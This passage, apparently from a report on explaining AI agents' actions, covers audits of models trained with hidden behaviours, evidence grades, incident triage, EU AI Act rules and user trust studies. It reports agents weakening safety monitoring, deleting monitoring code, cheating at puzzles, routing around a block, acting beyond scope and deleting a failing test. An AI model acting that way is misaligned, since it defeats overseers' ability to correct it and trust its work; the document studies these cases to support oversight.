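A true explanation was the most useful information, and a false one was slightly worse than none, but someone investigating a real agent doesn't know whether its explanation is true. Relevance patching helped in all three cases, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features) and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact it was reading, whether or not the rule used that fact. Even the best method gave only modest gains, and no method got far above chance when a rule depended on four facts. The models had only two billion parameters, so the methods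 may rank differently on large agents.

Success also depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the target to complete. With that tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had received the stronger training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using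 harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military.

A method's success rate on one kind of organism is therefore a poor estimate of $d$ for a real agent, whose motives nobody planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a valid organism must reliably show the behaviour and remain as capable as the original model. It also considers whether the organism's reasoning and activations still look natural, which earlier studies rarely measured. These are sensible minimum standards, but an organism could meet them all and still be easier to interpret than a model that developed a similar motive by itself.

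Some motives are also easier to recover than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes agents with 36 profiles, each combining one of four motivations with one of nine belief systems. The researchers identified the motivation from behaviour alone 98 to 100% of the time, but they identified evil belief systems only 43.0% of the time and good ones 30.5%. Motivations directly changed how often the agents did certain things, while agents with different beliefs often acted alike. The 98 to 100% figure is an upper limit, because real investigators don't have a list of four motivations to choose from.

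A harder check would use two models that take the same bad action for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a trial version, in which an agent has to repay a friend named Thompson by sending money to the friend's email address. One model has secret instructions to send the money to a nearly identical address ending in "thompsom". The other has no such instructions and does the task, but the researchers edit its context so that the friend's address is misspelled everywhere. In both transcripts, the money goes to the same wrong address. An investigator should be able to write a report that incriminates the first model and clears the second. The paper calls this version hacky and gives no results. If investigators could do this reliably with less artificial pairs, it would be much better evidence that their method works than finding a motive they already suspected,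 because a method that finds bad intent everywhere would wrongly incriminate the innocent model.

### From "consistent with" to "established"

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers match the wording of a claim to its evidence. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what that behaviour causes, and why it happens. Only experiments that intervene on a suspected cause and test other explanations can support a claim about why a model behaves as it does. Without such experiments, they want researchers to downgrade any statement about intent or mechanism to a statement about behaviour.

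Claims about why an agent acted also differ in strength. The examples for the grades below use the refund agent and its invented replay figures. At every grade, the claim has to include the alternative action and the situations the claim covers.

| Grade | Evidence | What someone may say |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | The explanation fits the transcript, but so do others. | "The agent may have followed the note about high scores." |
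| Suggested | An attribution score, a remark in the reasoning or an activation reading points to it, but nobody has changed the factor. | "There are signs that the note contributed." |
| Supported | Changing the factor changed the rate of the action, by more than chance or trivial edits would. | "In this conversation, the note raised the refund rate from 12% to 40%." |
| Strongly supported | The explanation also predicted new cases, did better than its rivals and agreed with an independent method. | "The agent gives refunds for late parcels largely because it follows past ratings." |
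| Established | Another team has repeated the results, and the methods have identified known motives in comparable models. | "This agent follows past ratings when it handles complaints, and the shop can plan on that basis." |

An explanation of a single refund also needs a probability, even at the highest grade, because some refunds would have happened without the note. Different parts of an explanation can have different grades. The claim that Kimi K2 Thinking took its shortcut to avoid effort is at least supported, since it took the shortcut less often when there was less work. The claim that it didn't know the user would object is only consistent with the evidence. Claims about the effect of a piece of text can reach the higher grades with enough replays, but few claims about motives could count as established today, because the methods for identifying motives have had mixed results on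 planted ones.

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to give any explanation more than the lowest grade, and it is better to say that than to overrate one. According to ABC News, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Low-grade evidence doesn't have to delay a response. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, incident reports and further investigation, and that the standard of evidence should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. The shop could delete the note about high scores the day someone finds it, and still say only that the note may have caused the refund.

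## Using explanations in audits and after incidents

People use explanations of agents' actions mainly in routine audits, incident reviews and accountability reviews. A routine audit can usually work with weaker evidence than a review that may blame the model's developer for a loss.

### Routine audits

A routine audit checks whether successful actions were based on the right policy and the right data. Suppose an airline's auditor reviews 200 of last week's cancellations, all of which satisfied the passenger. For each one, the auditor asks which rule led to the cancellation and where the booking number came from. A cancellation passes if it was based on a rule that allowed it, but fails if it was based on a note saying that passengers give high ratings when an agent agrees to their requests, even if a rule would also have allowed the cancellation.

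An attribution score is usually enough evidence for this, because the auditor is looking for patterns and making small decisions, such as rewording a rule, correcting some data or checking more runs. But the auditor must allow for the tool's errors. Liu and colleagues' system found the right policy source for about 86% of their benchmark questions. At that rate, it would be wrong about 28 times in 200. If 30 of the cancellations appear to rest on something other than policy, most of those findings could be errors, but if 90 do, the agent very probably has a problem. Reading 20 of the suspicious runs by hand would better estimate the error rate on the airline's data.

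Audit findings are easily lost. Huo and colleagues observe that developers can inspect trajectories on monitoring platforms but rarely turn these checks into automated tests. In open-source agent projects, only about 7 to 8% of tests cover security, performance, policy compliance and similar requirements. If the audit finds that ratings influence cancellations, the airline should add a test that combines a tempting note with a booking the policy does not allow, and run it on every new version of the agent.

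### Checking 10,000 runs a day

A company can't fully investigate every run, so it needs triage. It can run automatic flags on everything, use quick attribution on the flagged runs and a random sample, and reserve edited replays for a few cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly proposes sending only the most suspicious flagged incidents to human auditors or investigating agents. It warns that investigation takes so much labour that a large number of false alarms would make it infeasible.

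A hypothetical company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with 20 tool calls in each. Twenty of those runs contain a serious action that the company would want explained. Simple rules, such as "refund without a request" or "new attempt after a blocked call", flag 16 of these 20 runs and about 100 (1%) of the others, so about one in seven of the 116 flagged runs is serious. The company adds 200 unflagged runs chosen at random and, in each of the resulting 316 runs, asks two questions about each of five important actions.

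Published times give a rough idea of how long this takes. Checking and recording a tool call took 8.3 milliseconds in tests by Nian and colleagues. The complete system of Liu and colleagues took 7.4 seconds to answer each question about one action, so ten questions about a run would take 74 seconds. Replays would take much longer. If the company investigates five runs a day, compares four versions of each with 100 replays per version, and lets each replay continue for five ten-second turns, the replays would add up to about 28 hours of running time per day.

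| Stage | Runs covered | Machine time per day | Machine time if it covered all 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flags | 10,000 | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Attribution | 316 | 6.5 hours | 8.6 days |
| Edited replays | 5 | 28 hours | 6.3 years |

Attribution for every run would fully occupy nine graphics processors. A single proxy model, which took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per question, would need only three or four but would be less accurate. Leave-one-out took 9.6 to 12.9 seconds with the same small models and would need 12 to 15. A large company could afford any of these, but it would struggle to find people to read the results. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each run, the 316 selected runs would take 53 hours and all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. Replaying every run would be infeasible even if the work were automated.

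The random sample is there because the flags miss four serious runs a day. Each day, the sample has about an 8% chance of including one of them, so over a month it should include two or three. The company needs the sample to find problems that its rules did not anticipate.

### Choosing a remedy

After an incident, reviewers have to work out how to prevent the action from happening again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

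Sometimes clarifying the instructions is enough to fix the problem. In one case from the same article, Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one particular tool, but it broke this instruction when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared after a researcher clarified what the model should do if the tool did not work.

However, an agent can get around a filter without being rebellious. Mythos 5 apparently had no goal beyond its security exercise, but in some replays it looked for another route after an added line ended its original plan. A company should therefore replay the incident with the proposed remedy in place and see whether the agent stops, asks for permission or tries something else. This tests the remedy directly, even if the motive is unclear. The replay is less useful if the agent may recognise it as a test, so signs of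 concealment are a reason to choose the stronger safeguards whatever the replay shows.

The company also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent knowingly defied its user and would get around a simple block, $L$ the loss if it did, and $C$ the extra cost of a stronger safeguard that would prevent the loss. The stronger safeguard is worth having if

$$qL > C.$$

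If the loss would be €2 million and the safeguard costs €50,000, the company should install it whenever $q$ is above 2.5%, even though confusion may be a much more likely explanation. If the loss would be €100,000, the threshold is 50%. More investigation is worthwhile mainly when it could move $q$ across the threshold.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigations matter even if, as some sceptics believe, developers would not withdraw a profitable model whatever the findings. Developers have many other options, such as accepting a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, or giving their safety teams more staff and computing power. The article also recommends finding out how common the behaviour is and under what conditions it does the most harm. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and was very difficult to stop by prompting, but it mostly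 stopped cheating when playing against a human. That is somewhat reassuring, although a developer would still need to check whether the presence of people has the same effect on real work.

### When an explanation becomes an excuse

An explanation can make an incident sound less serious than it was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. These cases support the point that a bad action doesn't prove bad intent, but they were chosen for their benign explanations, so they don't show how common such explanations are.

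Some explanations are worrying even though the models don't seem to have been plotting against anyone. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's goals outweighed the riskiness of those actions. Gemini models took undesirable actions because they often perceived their environment as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Both tendencies could cause real damage, so calling them "benign" understates the risk.

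The developer also has an interest in the mildest explanation, because confusion suggests a one-off mistake, while recklessness suggests a problem with training. Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 incident was the milder one, though that could have happened without bad faith. A sensible precaution is to hold explanations that excuse the model to the same standard as those that incriminate it, and to test any claim of confusion in replays before publishing it.

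Clear evidence that the agent was confused excuses only the agent. Anyone who wrote contradictory instructions, or approved the agent for work in which a misunderstanding could do serious harm, may still be responsible.

### Who contributed what

An accountability review examines what the developer, the deployer and the user each contributed to an agent's action. The developer trained the model, the deployer put the agent to work, and the user gave it a task. Reviewers may decide who pays compensation, who has to make changes, or whether a contract or law was broken. An explanation of the action is only part of the evidence, because reviewers also need to know who could have changed each cause, what those parties knew at the time, and what they had a duty to do.

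Investigators cannot use edited replays to divide responsibility into shares. In an invented example, the refund agent gives an unrequested refund in 40% of replays, and investigators try three changes separately.

| Change | Who could have made it | Refund rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% | |
| Delete the note about high scores | The shop | 12% | 28 points |
| Add a rule that refunds require a request | The shop | 5% | 35 points |
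| Train the model to give less weight to past ratings | The developer | 8% | 32 points |

The reductions add up to 95 points, although there were only 40 to remove, because any one of the changes would have prevented most of the refunds. Shapley values would add up correctly, but they would describe only how the causes combine and couldn't establish who ought to have acted. If the developer had warned the shop that the model follows past ratings, the shop would be more responsible, but every number in the table would stay the same.

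Attribution scores are even less suitable for assigning blame, because only text in the agent's history can get a score. A user's message or a stranger's email can score highly, but the model's training or a missing safeguard cannot get a score at all. In the airline case, the passenger's request is the correct source of the booking number, but the passenger is not responsible if the agent cancels the wrong kind of booking. When an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email and sends private data to a stranger, the email is again the correct source, but the trace would not show that the deployer had let an agent that reads strangers' emails handle private data.

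People who use such traces to decide who is at fault will tend to blame users and outsiders too much, and developers and deployers too little. Liu and colleagues claim much less for their traces, but the word "source" is easy to misread as the party at fault. An audit report should therefore state separately who controlled each source and who could have prevented its effect.

Blame can also fall on the last person who approved an action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak human oversight, while current logs mostly record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. For instance, a log might show that a manager approved a wrong payment but not that the manager had 200 approvals to do in an hour and saw only a one-line summary of each. A review based on that log would probably blame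 the manager, even though the deployer had made careful checking impossible.

Outsiders often lack the information to judge how much the developer contributed to an incident. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. According to a published synopsis, most developers shared little information about safety or evaluations. A developer may have run tests without publishing them, in which case a customer can't easily find out whether the developer already knew about a tendency that later caused an incident.

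The Index also rates autonomy on numbered levels, with less human involvement at higher levels. The AI Agent Index website puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Agents for businesses are at levels 1 to 2 during design but 3 to 5 once deployed, so a reviewer who wants to know how much control people had should look at records from actual use. The Index describes agents as they were in 2025, and newer products may differ.

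### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has rules on logs and explanations for high-risk systems, which include only some agents. The main logging duties do not apply yet. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in regulated products.

*Article 12*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't mention recording the full context an agent had at each step. A log that meets these requirements could therefore still be useless for an edited replay.

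*Article 26*, also from the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It also requires them to report serious incidents and to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The logging requirement may not cover all of an agent's reasoning text, because the model's provider may hold some that the deployer never receives.

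These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk under Annex I. An agent already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

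The regulation gives the EU's AI Office a new power to order companies to explain their AI systems and to keep the data needed to check compliance. This could lead to explanations sooner. The power covers many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Customers can't use it to demand an explanation.

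### The right to an explanation

People affected by a decision have rights under two laws, one of which is the AI Act. *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

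It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 regulation did not postpone it, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems listed in Annex III do not apply until December 2027.

The older right, already in force, comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions that concern them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR provides an explanation. Article 86 is therefore most useful when a person formally makes the decision but relies mainly on the AI system's output.

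The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right to an explanation in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but does not have to reveal its algorithm. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it may have to give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

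Because the court focused on what the company actually applied, a reason that an agent makes up afterwards would probably not meet its standard, however sensible it sounds. A replay result might meet it more easily. "With €200 more monthly income, the agent would have approved the application in 90 of 100 replays" gives an applicant something specific to check and dispute. C-203/22 concerned a credit score, and the court did not rule on explanations of this kind for language-model agents.

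The table shows how these laws would probably apply to some agents' actions once the postponed rules take effect.

| Action | AI Act logging duties | Individual right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent refuses a private customer's loan without human involvement | Yes | Yes, under the GDPR |
| An agent ranks job applicants, and a recruiter mostly follows the ranking | Yes | Yes, under Article 86 or the GDPR |
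| An agent controls a safety component of a power grid | Yes | Not under Article 86 |
| An agent cancels the wrong flight booking | Probably not | Only if the effect on the passenger is significant enough |
| An agent gives a customer an unrequested refund | No | Probably not, because the effect is small |
| A coding agent deletes a failing test | Usually not | No, because this is not a decision about a person |

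Splitting a task among several agents may not avoid the rules. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined outputs influence a decision about an individual. Human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk either. But a system is exempt if its provider judges that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An agent that collects documents for a loan officer might be exempt, even though a document it overlooks could decide the application.

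## Whether explanations help people trust agents correctly

An employee who has to approve an agent's refund needs to know whether the refund is right, and an explanation can be faithful without helping with that. Well-placed trust means relying on the agent when it is right and checking or overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting its wrong actions is over-reliance, and rejecting its right ones is under-reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Someone may distrust an agent but still approve its actions because checking takes too long.

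### More reliance, worse decisions

In an invented example, an employee reviews 100 refunds proposed by an agent, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right refunds approved (of 60) | 45 | 51 |
| Wrong refunds approved (of 40) | 12 | 26 |
| All refunds approved | 57 | 77 |
| Correct decisions | 73 | 65 |

The explanations made the employee rely on the agent more, but they also led to eight more mistakes. If $p$ is the share of the agent's actions that are right, $h$ the share of right actions the employee accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is

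$$A = p\,h + (1-p)(1-f).$$

An explanation raises $A$ only if $p\,\Delta h > (1-p)\,\Delta f$, where $\Delta$ is the change the explanation causes. Here $\Delta h$ is 0.10 and $\Delta f$ is 0.35, so the same explanations would have improved the employee's score if the agent had been right more than 78% of the time. The employee would still have accepted wrong refunds more than twice as often as without explanations.

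*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI adviser that was right in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when people saw a single overall recommendation to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. People followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Earlier experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in early studies where explanations seemed to help people make better decisions with AI, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their results, though using the AI alone would have been more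 accurate still.

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

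In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easy. This suggests that an explanation should help people find out whether the agent is right, not just give them a reason to believe it. For a proposed refund, that means linking to the customer's message rather than writing a paragraph about the value of happy customers.

### People reading plans, traces and reasoning

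Agents now often show users a plan before acting or a trace of their steps afterwards. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Everyone saw the agent's plan, but only some could edit it or step in while the agent carried it out. Most people trusted the plan whether or not it was sound. Trust matched the plan's quality for 75 to 97% of people in each group on the three tasks with good plans, but for only 3 to 27% on the three with flawed plans.

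The flawed plans belonged to the riskier tasks, so higher stakes did not make people suspicious enough. Letting people edit the plans helped little. One plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent then missed a transaction. Nobody got the right result without editing that plan, and only 10 to 13% did in the groups that could edit it. Editing also made the good plans slightly worse. The experiment can't show whether people would have judged better without seeing a plan, because every group saw one.

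*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing what a web-browsing agent had done. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent had answered questions correctly, and half of its answers were wrong. The standard display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new display also showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence.

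| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is about two judgements out of 48, so it could easily be due to chance. The higher confidence in wrong judgements is more worrying, although it too comes from a very small study. One possible cause is that the new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

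An earlier study in the same paper suggests why traces can mislead. People caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who missed errors often said the process had looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays, but a sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them contains a mistake.

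*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested reasoning text on people who mostly could not check the answer themselves. Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1 to hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
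|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their data support this for one-sided arguments but not for full reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Showing arguments for and against an answer seems best when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

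Making people think before they decide has also had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third answered both and a fourth answered neither. The group asked only about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

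### AXIS: explanations from a simulator

Users could perhaps judge an agent better if its explanations came from experiments instead of its own account. AXIS, a system presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference on autonomous agents, produces explanations in this way. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, applied it to cars in simulated traffic. The cars used conventional planning software, and a language model investigated their behaviour:

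1. AXIS turns the recorded traffic into text and gives it to the language model with the user's question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"
2. The model chooses a query for the simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently, or ask what one was doing at a given moment.
3. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns what happened, including the effects on things such as speed and safety.
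4. The model writes a provisional explanation and chooses another query. This continues for up to ten rounds, unless the model stops earlier.
5. The model combines the results into a final explanation.

In the lane-change case, another vehicle had cut in front of the car and slowed down to turn. In simulations, the car had to slow down if it stayed in its lane, and it did not change lanes if the other vehicle did not cut in. Without the simulator, the same kind of language model produced the incorrect explanation that the other vehicle had moved ahead and created space.

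The evaluation used Claude 3.5 instead of human users to rate the explanations and to predict the car's goal and next action from them. The table averages the results over the five language models that wrote explanations.

| Measure | No explanation | Language model alone | AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (1 to 5) | | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| Goal predicted correctly | 56% | 52% | 66% |
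| Next action predicted correctly | 53% | 53% | 57% |

On average, the judge liked the AXIS explanations no better but predicted the car's goal more accurately. The evidence that AXIS helped the judge predict the car's next action is weaker. These predictions improved with two of the five models and got worse with three, and most of the average gain came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose explanations without the simulator were especially misleading. The comparison also favours AXIS because it used the best-rated explanation from all of AXIS's rounds.

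AXIS did poorly when other drivers behaved irrationally or were hidden from view. The language models never simulated another driver acting irrationally, so they produced no evidence that such behaviour mattered. Gyevnár and colleagues call for a study with people, which should also test whether the explanations help them notice when the car has made a bad choice.

Applying the method to a language-model agent would require many edited replays for each query, which may be too slow for someone waiting to approve an action.

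### What users need that auditors do not

Raza and colleagues say that users need a means of recourse and explanations they can act on, while auditors need reproducible evidence. The refund agent example shows how different these needs can be.

| | Employee approving the refund | Auditor reviewing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two or three sentences | The full context and all tool results |
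| Contrast | Why a refund and not a tracking update | Several contrasts, including a full refund and a partial one |
| Uncertainty | "The customer has not asked for a refund." | Refund rates with and without the memory entry, with intervals |
| Something to check | A link to the customer's message | The files and settings needed to repeat the replays |

A short summary can omit the one detail that matters. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people ask an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. The sentence "I could not find the youth price, so I estimated it" would have been more useful than an account of which pages the agent had visited.

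That sentence also expresses the agent's uncertainty in a form the user can act on. Participants wanted to see which alternatives the agent had passed over, and whether it had failed to find information or had found something that contradicted the request. Users usually won't work this out from the log, though an auditor can.

Users also need help choosing what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests missed. People fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

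In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the required test, but their extra checks were often too general, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. The results suggest that naming a specific risk is better advice than "please review the code", although the study did not vary explanations and so doesn't show that proposing this test would have helped.

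Users may also want to control what an agent does next. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners wanted more transparency about what agents do. They asked for a record of the agent's actions and clearer ways to limit those actions. One had asked an agent to change a single project, but it changed others too.

### Whether to show an explanation that may be unfaithful

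An agent's stated reason may have had nothing to do with its action, and it is hard for users to notice this. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces from the model that had produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. This is a good reason not to show unverified explanations, at least when they include only reasons in favour of the agent's choice.

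Seeing an agent's evidence does not always prevent misplaced trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), physicians preferred the reasoning of a model with visible tool use in 84% of 315 cases, but they sometimes relied on its wrong answers. The study had only three physicians. The comparison model could not use tools, so the preference may reflect better reasoning as well as the way it was displayed.

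But hiding an explanation also removes clues that something is wrong. When Palod and colleagues' participants found a reasoning trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Participants also made slightly more correct judgements with each kind of explanation (56 to 60%) than with the answer alone (54%). An unfaithful explanation can still contain claims that a user can check. If the refund agent writes that the customer demanded a refund, the user can see from the message that this is false, whatever actually led to the refund.

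There is therefore more reason to show the explanation when the user can check it quickly, and more reason to withhold it when the user can't and the action is hard to reverse. For the refund, the interface could first show the customer's message and the retrieved memory entry, since both come from the log rather than the agent's account. It could then show the agent's own reason, marked as unverified, although none of these studies tested whether such a label works. For a large payment that the employee can't check, a persuasive explanation is probably worse than none, and it would be safer to hold the payment until someone can check it.
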